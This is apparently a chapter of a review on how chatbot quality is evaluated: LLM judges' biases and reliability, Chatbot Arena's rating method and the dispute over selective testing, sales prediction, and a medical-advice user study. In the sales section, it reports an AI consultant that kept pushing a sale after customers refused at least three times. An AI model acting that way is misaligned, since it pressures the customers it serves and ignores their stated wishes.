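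In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) tried both single scores and pairwise choices, in which the judge reads two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. Pairwise choices can reveal smaller differences, but the number of pairs to compare grows quickly, from 45 for ten chatbots to 190 for twenty.

With either method, the prompt can include a reference answer, which helps when the judge might get the facts wrong. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 compare answers to ten maths questions, showing each pair in both orders. GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 cases, including one with an elementary problem that it could solve on its own. When the prompt told it to solve the problem before grading, it still failed in 6 cases, often by copying a mistake from an answer it was grading. When it solved the problem in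 a separate step and then received its own solution as a reference, it failed in 3.

Judges also need the whole conversation in one prompt. When Zheng and colleagues put each turn in its own prompt, GPT-4 had trouble locating the chatbot's previous reply and sometimes judged the wrong text.

### MT-Bench and the effect of ties

MT-Bench, the benchmark that made LLM judges popular, has 80 questions, each with a follow-up. One asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. Six chatbots answered the questions, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared pairs of answers.

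Zheng and colleagues defined agreement between two kinds of judge as the probability that a randomly chosen judge of each kind would give the same verdict on a randomly chosen question. GPT-4 judged each pair of answers in both orders, and they counted a verdict that changed with the order as a tie. The table shows the results for the first turn.

| | GPT-4 and a person | Two people | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
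| All verdicts | 66% | 63% | 33% |
| Without ties | 85% | 81% | 50% |

The well-known figures exclude ties. They are higher than the figures with ties partly because chance agreement is more likely when ties are excluded. By the coefficient S, which corrects for chance by treating all options as equally likely, GPT-4's agreement with people is 0.70 without ties and 0.49 with them. Agreement between two people is 0.62 without ties and 0.45 with them.

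Leaving out ties removes more than a third of the comparisons between GPT-4 and people, including the difficult ones. The published counts imply that when either GPT-4 or the person declared a tie, the other agreed only about a third of the time. To find out whether a new version of a chatbot is better than the old one, an evaluator needs a judge that can recognise when there is no difference.

Leaving out ties can make a weak judge look nearly as good as a strong one. Zheng and colleagues used 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people put the same question to two anonymous chatbots and choose the better answer. Without ties, GPT-4 agreed with these votes 87 per cent of the time, Claude 84 per cent and GPT-3.5 83 per cent. With ties, the figures were 64, 53 and 54 per cent. Claude and GPT-3.5 gave many fewer clear verdicts than GPT-4, and leaving out ties discarded the cases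 in which they had contradicted themselves.

Agreement also depended on which chatbots were compared. It rose from about 70 per cent for chatbots with similar win rates to nearly 100 per cent for chatbots with very different ones. The six chatbots in MT-Bench ranged from LLaMA-13B, which had no training in following instructions, to GPT-4, so the average includes many easy pairs.

When people disagreed with GPT-4, Zheng and colleagues showed them its verdict. People considered it reasonable in 75 per cent of cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34 per cent. GPT-4's verdict may have pointed out things they had missed, but a well-written explanation from anyone might also have persuaded them. Showing them another person's reasons would have helped to distinguish these possibilities.

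### Changes of order, wording and model

Most language models used as judges give consistent results when they repeat a judgement. A setting called temperature controls how randomly a model chooses words, and at zero the same prompt gives nearly the same answer each time. However, consistency on one exact prompt does not show that the score would stay the same after a change that should not affect it.

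A language model's verdict can depend on the order of the answers it compares. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, then asked three models to judge the two similar answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders in 65 per cent of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46 per cent and Claude-v1 in 24 per cent. Claude-v1 chose whichever answer came first in 75 per cent of cases. Renaming the assistants raised its consistency to 56 per cent, so part of the inconsistency came from a preference for the name "Assistant A". The test was deliberately hard, with answers so similar that even people could not always tell them apart.

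Newer models' verdicts can still change with the order in which they see the options. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 compared proposals for research projects, and its verdicts on significance and clarity stayed the same only 72 to 76 per cent of the time when the researchers reversed the order. Evaluators can run each comparison in both orders and count a changed verdict as a tie. They can also randomise the order, which balances out the effect in a chatbot's average but leaves each verdict as unreliable as before. Zheng and colleagues raised GPT-4's consistency from 65 to 77.5 per cent by adding three worked examples to the prompt, but warned that a consistent judge is not necessarily accurate.

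The form of the question also affects a judge's score. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, the judge that scored 0.93 on unanimous turns with a yes-or-no question scored only 0.63 on the same turns with a rating scale. Some drop is expected because a scale offers more ways to be wrong, but this one is large for turns on which nobody disagreed. Results also vary by language. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Fu and Liu that tested five judges in 25 languages and found an average kappa of about 0.3, with lower values for languages with little training text.

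Replacing the judge model affects absolute scores more than rankings. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), a benchmark for long conversations, used three judges for 77,481 decisions. Qwen 3.6 gave scores 3 to 4 percentage points higher than the other two, but all three ranked the chatbots almost identically, with rank correlations of at least 0.98. A company could probably use any of the three to compare two chatbots, but to track one chatbot over a year it has to keep the same judge or rescore the old conversations, because switching to a more lenient judge would look like an improvement in the chatbot.

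### Testing judges with item response theory

Exam boards use item response theory to estimate students' ability and the difficulty of the questions at the same time. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) applied it to LLM judges in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*. A text to be rated takes the place of the student, and a version of the judge's prompt takes the place of the exam question. The researchers used four versions: the original, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks and one with a few words replaced by synonyms.

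For each version, the probability that the judge gives a text a rating of k or higher is

P(rating ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − βₖ)))

Here θ is the text's latent quality, the same for all four versions. The threshold βₖ is the quality at which a text has a 50 per cent chance of being rated k or higher, and α is how sharply ratings change with quality. If α is 2 and the threshold for a 4 is 1, a text of quality 1 has a 50 per cent chance of being rated 4 or higher, and a text of quality 2 has an 88 per cent chance.

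Choi and colleagues tested the judge by itself before comparing it with people. To measure consistency across four versions of the prompt, they grouped the texts by rating under each version and calculated how much latent quality varied within the groups. They then divided the standard deviation of the four results by their mean, and regarded a value of up to 0.10 as acceptable.

This measure does not detect a change that shifts every score equally. If a typing error made the judge add one point to every score, and no text had been at the top of the scale, the same texts would still be grouped together and the measure would be zero. An evaluator who cares about absolute scores should therefore also compare the average rating under each version.

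They also calculated marginal reliability,

ρ = var(θ̂) / (var(θ̂) + average σ²)

where θ̂ is the estimated quality of a text and σ² is the uncertainty of that estimate. Choi and colleagues used the conventional minimum of 0.70. The table shows marginal reliability for replies from Topical-Chat, the collection of conversations that Mehri and Eskenazi had used for USR.

| Judge | Understandable | Natural | Coherent | Engaging | Grounded in facts |
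|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4o | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.49 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.34 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.43 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.73 |

No judge reached a marginal reliability of 0.70 for whether a reply was understandable. This was a yes-or-no question, and four yes-or-no answers give little information about fine differences, especially if nearly all the replies are understandable. For the three qualities that judges had rated on a three-point scale, switching to a five-point scale raised marginal reliability to at least 0.90 for every judge. A seven-point scale did not consistently raise it further.

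Consistency across prompts was harder to achieve. Of the five qualities, GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick met both standards only for whether a reply was grounded in facts, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Scout and both Qwen models met both for none. Across all 14 qualities in the study, including those of summaries and single answers, GPT-4o met both standards for six, Gemini 2.5 Flash for three, Qwen3-235B for two, each Llama model for one and Qwen3-30B for none.

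More detailed prompts made some judges more consistent, but not others. With detailed instructions and a request to reason first, GPT-4o's inconsistency on naturalness fell from 0.28 to 0.01. GPT-4o-mini's rose from 0.21 with detailed instructions alone to 0.47 when it was also asked to reason first. Evaluators therefore have to test a prompt on the model they will use as the judge.

Choi and colleagues describe θ as a text's genuine quality, but the model estimates θ from one judge's ratings, so, like a true score, θ includes that judge's stable biases. Only their comparison with human ratings can reveal these biases. They recommend this comparison only for judges that have passed the earlier tests, although they publish results for all seven judges.

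On Topical-Chat, the gap in latent quality between the best-rated and worst-rated replies was 1.7 to 3.2 times as wide for the judges as for people. Choi and colleagues also compared the distributions of latent quality using the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far one distribution would have to shift to match the other. This measure does not compare ratings of the same text, so a judge that ranked every reply in the reverse of people's order could still have a distance of zero. Correlations between people's and judges' ratings of the same texts were only about 0.2 to 0.5. Choi and colleagues conclude that people and judges measure the same qualities of text on different scales, but with correlations this low, judges may be measuring something partly different.

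### Length, a model's own text and confused criteria

Zheng and colleagues tested for length bias using 23 answers that each contained a numbered list. They had GPT-4 reword each list without adding information, then inserted the new list before the original. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded answer in 21 of the 23 cases, and GPT-4 did in 2. This test is easy to pass because the repetition is obvious, whereas most padding consists of new sentences that the reader does not need.

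A judge's preference for its own writing is harder to show, because its answers may really be better. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10 per cent higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25 per cent higher. But GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, and the judges also favoured some other models, so Zheng and colleagues considered the result inconclusive. *Hy-MultiTurn* adjusted for each judge's leniency and each chatbot's ability, and found that models from the judge's own family had an advantage of only 0.4 percentage points, which was not significant. Its judges decided many specific items, however, and a general question about which answer is better probably leaves more room for a preference in style.

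Judges can also score the wrong quality. Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, compared GPT-3.5's ratings of news summaries on four qualities with experts' ratings. GPT-3.5's fluency ratings correlated more strongly with the experts' ratings of a different quality than with their fluency ratings. Its ratings of the four qualities were also more closely related to one another than the experts' were, so the halo effect was stronger in GPT-3.5 than in the experts.

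Hu and colleagues made 18 altered versions of each of 1,000 good texts, with each alteration designed to damage one quality. Changing facts so that they contradicted the source lowered the score GPT-3.5 gave for avoiding contradictions by up to 3.7 points on a five-point scale. It also lowered the grammar score by 2.8 points, although the grammar was still correct. Swapping the positions of sentences, which should damage coherence, lowered the coherence score by only 0.15 points.

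Fuller definitions barely reduced the confusion between qualities. Hu and colleagues tried five descriptions of each quality, from the bare term to an account of what each score means, and GPT-3.5 behaved almost the same with all of them. Human annotators did respond to the wording, and detailed definitions brought their judgements closest to what the researchers expected. Telling the judge to ignore other problems brought small, unstable improvements. GPT-4 matched experts' scores better overall but seemed to confuse the qualities even more.

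Hu and colleagues tested models from 2023 on summaries, paraphrases and descriptions of data, so current judges may do better on conversations. Choi and colleagues found that detailed instructions can make a judge more consistent, but a judge can also confuse two qualities consistently. An evaluator can easily repeat Hu and colleagues' test, for example by taking a kind reply about returning shoes and changing only the deadline to a wrong date. If the empathy score falls, it partly measures accuracy.

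### Agreement among judges

Judges can agree because they make the same mistakes, but some evaluators use several judges and treat their agreement as reassurance. The three judges in *Hy-MultiTurn* had a kappa of 0.84, which is higher than most human annotators reach. However, Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred 21 of the 23 padded answers, so they must have agreed on the wrong verdict for at least 19 of them.

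Different companies train their models on much of the same public text, and some models are trained on the output of others. Prometheus, an open-source judge that Hu and colleagues tested, was trained on data produced by GPT-4, and it also confused the qualities. Suppose 40 per cent of the variance in each judge's scores comes from quality, 50 per cent from habits that all the judges share, and 10 per cent from the judge's own errors. Any two judges' scores will then correlate at 0.90, but each judge's scores will correlate with quality at only 0.63. Averaging the scores does not remove the effect of the shared habits, as is also true with human annotators.

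Model judges can also agree often simply because they are less noisy than people. In *Distill, Debate, Discover*, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 gave the same verdict on 82 per cent of comparisons. Each agreed with people on about 64 per cent, and people agreed with one another on 44 per cent. Most of the disagreements involved ties. Two people chose opposite winners only 10 per cent of the time, and a person and a judge did so 7 to 10 per cent of the time.

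Correlations can help separate these explanations. If two judges correlate at 0.81 and two people at 0.49, and all of them measure the same thing, the attenuation formula implies that a judge and a person should correlate at √(0.81 × 0.49), or 0.63. If they correlate at only 0.40, what the judges have in common differs from what the people have in common. The formula cannot detect a bias that judges and people share.

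### Tests for replacing human annotators

A correlation of 0.60 with human ratings is not enough to decide whether to use a judge, because an individual human annotator might do no better. Calderon and colleagues designed the *alternative annotator test* for making this decision. It requires at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 items.

The test leaves out one annotator at a time and asks whether that annotator or the judge is closer to the others. Suppose three experts label 100 replies as supportive or unsupportive. The judge is closer than the first expert to the other two on 14 replies, the expert is closer on 22, and they are equally close on 64. Equal results count for both, so the judge is at least as good on 78 per cent of replies and the expert on 86 per cent. The judge wins if

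judge's share > annotator's share − ε

by a statistically significant amount. The margin ε allows for the fact that a judge is cheaper. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers. They repeat the comparison for every annotator, correct for the number of tests, and accept the judge if it wins against at least half of them.

The margin can decide whether a judge passes. In this example, the judge's 78 per cent has to be significantly higher than 66 per cent if the annotators are experts, or 76 per cent if they are crowdworkers. Before the correction for multiple tests, it is significantly higher than 66 per cent but not 76 per cent. A judge can therefore pass against experts even if the experts are closer to their colleagues more often than the judge is.

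Calderon and colleagues tested whether six models from 2024 could replace human annotators on ten datasets. At least one model passed on nine of them with some form of prompt. No model passed on MT-Bench, although GPT-4o was at least as good as a randomly chosen expert on 77 per cent of items. The MT-Bench sample had only 120 items with about two experts each, so there was usually just one other expert to compare with. The failure means that the evidence was too weak to justify replacing the experts, and doesn't show that GPT-4o was worse than them.

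Results also varied between qualities within a dataset. In one dataset, four experts had assessed chatbot replies to queer teenagers seeking emotional support. All the models passed on sensitivity, but only one or two passed on each of five other qualities, and none passed on the remaining four. The failures often involved qualities that required more emotional intelligence or understanding of the context, which are probably the ones a support service would most want to measure.

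Crowdsourced ratings seldom suit this test, because different people rate different items. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapts the test to such data. A program repeatedly draws a random sample of items with three human labels each, then replaces one label per item with the judge's. The judge passes if the change is very unlikely to increase disagreement, measured as 1 minus Krippendorff's alpha, by more than 10 per cent. For example, if the human labels have an alpha of 0.30, the judge's labels may lower it to 0.23 but no further.

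They tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset with a standard prompt that asked for reasoning, and in 95 with each model's best prompt. Many of the models were small. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one prompt. One dataset, of object photographs, had known correct labels. On that dataset, nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as people, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed.

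The judges' results depended more on the task than on how much people agreed with each other. Gemini 3.1 Pro raised agreement on whether messages to chatbots were abusive from 0.72 to 0.73. On texts about loneliness, people had an alpha of 0.90, but the best judge lowered it to 0.61 and none passed. On the safety conversations in DICES, human agreement was only 0.20, and ten of the eleven judges lowered it further.

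Passing the test means less when the human labelers hardly agree with each other. In simulations, a judge that answered at random began to pass when human alpha fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. They also acknowledge that no test based on human labels can fully avoid a bias that people and the judge share.

A judge scores higher on both tests by matching what annotators have in common. Calderon and colleagues prove that the ideal judge on their test always gives the majority's label, or the average for numerical ratings. Such a judge would hide the differences between groups in DICES, and if several answers are defensible, it would also have the problem with forced choices that Guerdan and colleagues identified. Omar and colleagues suggest testing the judge separately within each group, which requires at least three labels per item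 from every group.

### Voice calls and health advice

Evaluations of spoken conversations show how much results can vary even with one judge and one set of calls. In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (Singh, Purwar and Srivastava, 2026), people, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 scored 242 customer service conversations with a voice chatbot. Half were about shop orders, and half were about telephone and internet problems. The chatbot had no information about the user, a fixed description of the user, or one that it updated during the conversation.

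The human average for turn efficiency was 76 to 97 per cent of the judges' average in every condition. The judges rated user experience about twice as high as people did. The largest gaps were in safety. In the telecom conversations, the human averages for two measures of safety were three to six times the judges'. For instance, without user information, the annotator's average for safety before irreversible actions was 0.98, and GPT-4.1's was about 0.18. In the shop conversations, the human averages for the same two measures were 1.1 to 1.8 times the judges'.

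Results for some measures also changed with the information the chatbot received. When it updated its description of the user in the shop conversations, human raters gave it half the score that GPT-4.1 did for avoiding unnecessary confirmations, but nearly twice the score that GPT-5 did. The chatbot held different conversations in each condition, so the change in results does not show that the judges were sensitive to the wording of their own prompts.

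Singh and colleagues compared averages, so even a ratio near 1 does not show that people and judges agreed about individual conversations. The human scores in these ratios came from one of three annotators. The other two also gave high safety scores, so one person's habits cannot explain the gap. But some of the human averages for "recall", which is ordinarily a proportion, were above 1. This suggests that the annotators and judges may not have been counting the same things, and that the rubric needs checking before the gap is attributed to the judges.

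*Ask or Answer* (2026) tested chatbots on conversations about health misinformation. The judge's scores correlated at 0.57 with the average of three doctoral students' ratings, and the rank correlation was 0.72. The students agreed fairly well, with Scott's pi between 0.63 and 0.78. If each student's ratings had a reliability of about 0.70, their average had a reliability of 0.88, and a perfect judge could have reached a correlation of 0.94. Noise in the students' ratings therefore explains little of the gap between 0.57 and a perfect correlation. The researchers call the judge a reliable proxy for people, but this claim is more convincing for ranking replies than for their exact scores. The judge was weakest on whether a reply took the user's circumstances into account, which was also where the students agreed least.

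### The case for LLM judges

The alternative to an LLM judge is more often one or two crowdworkers than a large panel of careful experts, and current models can already do better than one or two crowdworkers on many tasks. In 49 of the 71 combinations that passed Omar and colleagues' test, replacing a person with the judge increased agreement. They conclude that in those cases the judge was a better choice than another annotator from the same pool.

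A flawed judge can still be worth using. Müller and colleagues estimated the reliability of a single annotator at 0.30 for satisfaction with film recommendations. An annotator with that reliability correlates at 0.55 with the average of an unlimited number of annotators. A judge that correlates with that average at 0.70 is slightly better than the average of two annotators. Averaging five annotators would raise the correlation to 0.83, but running the same judge five times would bring little improvement.

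Judges do especially well when answers are clearly right or wrong. In *RouterWorld* (2026), a judge agreed with the majority of six experts on 92 per cent of 150 mostly objective items, while two experts agreed with each other on 95 per cent on average. *RouterWorld* describes the judge's reliability as human-level because its kappa with the majority equalled the experts' kappa with one another, at 0.84. But a majority vote contains less noise than one expert's answer and should be easier to match, so the judge's reliability is slightly below human level.

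Using a language model as the judge saves a lot of annotation time. Singh and colleagues' annotators needed 24 to 36 minutes per conversation and completed 10 to 15 a day, so one person would have taken 16 to 24 working days to score all 242. A model can score them again whenever the rubric changes, and if its developer has published it, other researchers can repeat the evaluation with the same judge years later. Human annotators get tired, leave, and interpret a guideline differently after a few hundred examples.

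Low cost also lets evaluators test situations that would be difficult or unethical to arrange with real users. In *Breakdowns in Conversational AI*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built user profiles from 298 ethically sensitive dialogues and had a language model play those users as they became more hostile over several turns. LLM judges then scored the chatbots' replies, and people did a small check.

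For rare failures, reading every conversation may matter more than judging each one perfectly. If 1 in 200 conversations contains a dangerous reply, a person who reads a random 100 has a 61 per cent chance of seeing none. Suppose a language model judge reads 10,000 conversations, finds 45 of the 50 dangerous ones and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. People then have about 145 conversations to read, nearly a third of them dangerous. They should also read a random sample of the conversations the judge did not flag, because otherwise nobody would find out about the five it missed.

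## Whether scores predict outcomes outside the evaluation

Evaluators have checked most chatbot scores against people's opinions, such as annotators' ratings or users' satisfaction. But people can like a reply that leads them to a bad decision. To find out whether a score predicts anything beyond opinion, evaluators need a record of what users did afterward, such as whether they bought something or chose the right medical care.

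### From votes to ratings

Chatbot Arena, the website that supplied some of the votes in Zheng and colleagues' study, opened in 2023 and became the best-known ranking of language models. A ranking by share of votes won would favour models that happened to face weak opponents. The Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model from 1952, which gives each model i a positive strength πᵢ and assumes that

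P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

Software finds the model strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. The Arena then converts them to a scale on which a 400-point difference corresponds to a tenfold difference in strength. A model with 1,300 points is therefore 1.78 times as strong as one with 1,200 (10^(100/400)), and the formula predicts that it will win 64 per cent of their contests (1.78/2.78).

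If a third model has 1,100 points, the first should beat it 76 per cent of the time, even if nobody has compared the two. This saves many comparisons, but it assumes that all voters' preferences fit on one scale. Suppose three equally large groups of voters rank three models A–B–C, B–C–A and C–A–B. A then beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two-thirds of the time. The Bradley–Terry model would give all three the same score and predict that each wins half the time against each of the others.

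The method also assumes that the contests stay comparable over time. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that the Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of its 243 public models to voters, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. The share of non-English questions rose from 23.9 per cent in April 2023 to 43.5 per cent in January 2025, but a retired model's score still reflects the older questions. In a simulation with four models and a changing mix of questions, retiring one model halfway through changed the order of the other three.

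### What a vote measures

Arena votes have face validity, meaning that they look like a sensible measure. Voters ask their own questions and judge the replies without knowing which models wrote them. New questions arrive every day, so a developer cannot simply train a model to memorise the test.

However, people vote as soon as they have read the replies. They may never find out whether the advice worked, and they can be influenced by things that have little to do with its quality. In 2024 the Arena's operators found that longer replies and more formatting, such as headings and lists, tended to win votes. They introduced an adjustment called style control, which adds these differences to the model:

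log odds that i beats j = difference in strength + γ × difference in length + similar terms for formatting

The software estimates γ from the votes, and the strengths then describe how the models would compare if their replies had the same length and formatting. Style control does not distinguish padding from useful detail, so if a reply is longer because it answers more of the question, the adjustment removes some of a legitimate advantage.

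The Arena's questions also represent some uses of chatbots better than others. Singh and colleagues note that its users are disproportionately software developers, and that one published sample of 33,000 conversations contained dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. A high score is better evidence that a model will please people like these voters than that it will help a shop's customers with returns.

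### Selective testing and the Arena's reply

Companies could test unreleased models on the Arena under false names and choose which one to release. Between January and March 2025, Singh and colleagues identified 27 private models from Meta, tested shortly before the release of Llama 4, and 10 from Google. They found none from academic laboratories.

The highest of several noisy scores is biased upward, even if each score is unbiased. If a company submits 27 identical copies of a model, and the error in each score has a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score will on average be about 20 points too high. As a test, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models between them.

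LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the two scores had overlapping confidence intervals, so the gap was ordinary noise. This is correct, and a gap of 17 points implies a win rate of only 52.4 per cent. But selecting the best score can produce a bias even when the differences are only noise. The programmer Simon Willison criticised LMArena's first replies on social media for not addressing this point.

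The two sides also disagreed about the size of the bias. Singh and colleagues simulated it but reported inconsistent gains of about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 points from twenty in another. LMArena objected that the result depended on how much the simulated variants differed, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. It estimated a bias of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrived. An 11-point advantage raises the expected win rate against an equal model from 50 to 51.6 per cent, which matters mainly when models have similar scores.

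If the variants a company tests really differ, the highest score is partly deserved. LMArena argued that helping companies find their best model is good. New votes after release will correct a score that was high by luck, but not one that is high because the company chose the variant that best suits Arena voters.

LMArena also rejected the claim that it had favoured large companies. It said that its testing policy had been public since March 2024, that any developer could submit models if there was capacity, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere, where several of Singh's colleagues worked. The dispute over open models was partly about definitions. LMArena criticised a figure of 8.8 per cent for open-source models because it left out models such as Llama, whose developers publish the weights but not everything else. *The Leaderboard Illusion* attributes 8.9 per cent of the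 Arena's data to fully open-source models and 29.7 per cent to these open-weight models. The total, 38.6 per cent, is close to LMArena's figure of 40.9 per cent for all open models.

The operators promised to mark retired models clearly. They also promised that if a company had tested more than ten models in parallel, they would label the released model's score "provisional" until that model had received 2,000 new votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* appeared at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, later in 2025. The Arena remained influential despite the criticism. In March 2026, Chen, Liu and colleagues still described public voting like the Arena's as a de facto standard for comparing models in *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce*. They also pointed out that researchers validate nearly all dialogue measures against human judgement,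 but seldom ask whether that judgement predicts what people do.

### Quality scores and purchases

Chen and colleagues tested whether scores predicted purchases on a Chinese matchmaking platform, where consultants sell subscriptions to parents looking for a partner for an adult child. Their criterion was a verified payment, whereas PARADISE had weighted its measures by how well they predicted satisfaction. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 60 conversations with human consultants from 1 to 5 on seven qualities. Of these conversations, 25 had led to a purchase.

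| Quality | Rank correlation with purchase |
|---|---|
| Eliciting the customer's needs | 0.368 |
| Pacing | 0.354 |
| Empathy | 0.178 |
| Accuracy about the product | 0.156 |
| Handling objections | 0.143 |
| Consistency with the brand | 0.138 |
| Memory of the conversation | 0.018 |
| Total score | 0.272 |

Only pacing (knowing when to advance the sale and when to wait) and eliciting needs remained significant after correction for seven tests. Chen and colleagues call the total "equal-weighted", but eliciting needs, empathy and pacing each count for 20 per cent of it, and the other qualities count for less. With equal weights, the correlation was 0.230 and not significant.

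A total score can predict an outcome less well than its best component does, because the other components add variation unrelated to the outcome. Suppose one score correlates with purchase at 0.36, another does not correlate with purchase at all, and the two scores are uncorrelated with each other and have equal variance. Their sum correlates with purchase at 0.36/√2, or about 0.25. If both scores correlated with purchase at 0.36, their sum would correlate with it at about 0.51, so adding scores can also improve prediction.

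The study is too small to show that this dilution happened. Chen and colleagues did not test the difference between 0.368 and 0.272, and by the usual approximation, the true value of the higher correlation could be anywhere from about 0.13 to 0.57. The highest of seven correlations is also likely to be partly due to luck, for the same reason as the highest of several Arena scores.

The correlations would also be much smaller in everyday use. Only 319 of the platform's 59,316 conversations, about 0.5 per cent, led to a purchase, so the researchers included a far higher share of buyers than a random sample would. If buyers and other customers differed in pacing scores by the same amount across all conversations, the correlation would be only about 0.06, and the score would be of little use for picking out the few conversations that end in a sale.

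#### How the pilot gave a reversed result

An earlier pilot with 14 conversations mixed human consultants with an AI one, which may explain why conversations without a sale scored higher on average (2.70) than those with a sale (2.48). All three sales came from human consultants, whose conversations the researchers had mostly drawn from completed transactions. They had chosen the ten AI conversations for high engagement. These produced no sales but scored well, especially on memory, where they averaged 3.70 against 2.60 for the human consultants.

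Comparing sales with non-sales therefore largely meant comparing human consultants with an AI. The unsuccessful conversations scored higher because the judge rated the AI highly on some qualities, not because good conversations put customers off. Among human consultants alone, conversations with buyers scored higher than those with non-buyers (2.82 versus 2.46). The pilot's reversed result was also uncertain, since the total score correlated positively, though not significantly, with a finer scale of customers' trust in the same 14 conversations.

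In six of ten full conversations, the AI kept selling after the customer had refused at least three times. This problem was also hard to see in single replies. When the researchers cut off conversations at 50 points and compared the AI's next reply with the consultant's, each won 19 times and they tied 12 times. The AI's replies scored higher for empathy.

#### What the purchases can show

All 60 conversations in the main study were with human consultants, so the results may not apply to an AI consultant. The results also do not show that better pacing causes sales because, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, a customer who already wants to buy makes any consultant look well paced. Conversation length does not explain the association between pacing and sales. After adjustment for length, each extra point for pacing was associated with 3.18 times the odds of a purchase (95 per cent confidence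 interval 1.39 to 7.24).

The researchers then proposed new weights, with 40 per cent for pacing and none for memory. The new total had a correlation of 0.351 with purchase, still no better than pacing alone. They had designed the weights using the pilot, but they also compared six sets of weights on the same 60 conversations and reported the best. To check for overfitting, they ran four tests, each time choosing weights using 45 conversations and testing them on the other 15. The average correlation was 0.294, against 0.179 for equal weights, but it varied so much between tests that the improvement could easily be due to chance.

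Whether a customer buys is a questionable measure of quality. The human consultants all used urgency to close sales, and some customers were elderly parents who bought on impulse late at night. Half of the successful conversations showed trust problems after the sale, and customers often mentioned refunds. A measure of sales pressure could predict purchases very well. It would then have good criterion validity for forecasting revenue but almost none for judging whether the company served its customers well.

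### People using chatbots for medical decisions

Medical decisions provide a better standard, because doctors can agree on the right answer in advance. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised, preregistered experiment in which 1,298 British adults were given medical scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to choose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the right action for each of the ten scenarios, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

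Some participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the three models.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The control group chose the right action about as often as the people with chatbots, and was significantly better at naming a relevant condition, with odds 1.76 times as high. Comparing people with the models alone is slightly unfair on conditions, because one relevant condition was enough and a model that lists many is more likely to include one, while people named only 1.33 on average. Still, most of the gap between the models alone and the people using them comes from the conversations.

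Information was lost in both directions between participants and chatbots. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in only 66 to 73 per cent of conversations, far less often than when they had the full scenario. In a sample of 30 transcripts, 16 participants began with incomplete information, and only seven of them added more symptoms later. Many participants also failed to use the chatbots' correct suggestions. Relevant conditions made up 34.0 per cent of those the chatbots mentioned and 38.7 per cent of those the participants finally listed, so participants were hardly better at picking out the right suggestions than if they had chosen at random.

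The chatbots could also give inconsistent advice. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. One conversation ended with advice to lie down in a dark room, and the other with advice to seek emergency care.

#### Exam questions as a predictor

Developers often support claims about medical chatbots with scores on licensing exam questions. Bean and colleagues matched 236 such questions from the MedQA benchmark to the conditions in their scenarios, then compared each model's exam score with the results of the people who used it. The exam score was higher than the users' score in 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario for choosing the right action, and in all 30 for naming a relevant condition. In several cases, a model scored above 80 per cent on the exam questions while its users scored below 20 per cent.

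The exam scores had little relation to users' results, so they also largely failed to show where users would do well or badly. Scores that do show this can be useful even if they are too high everywhere. This is a case of construct underrepresentation, because the exam tests whether a model can identify what is wrong with a patient, but not whether it can get the symptoms from somebody who does not know which ones matter, or explain the answer so that the person acts on it.

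#### Results with newer models

The experiment ran from August to October 2024 with three models much weaker than current ones, so its percentages are not good estimates for today's chatbots. Bean and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound and say it is unclear whether better models would help real users or only widen the gap between how models perform alone and how they perform with users.

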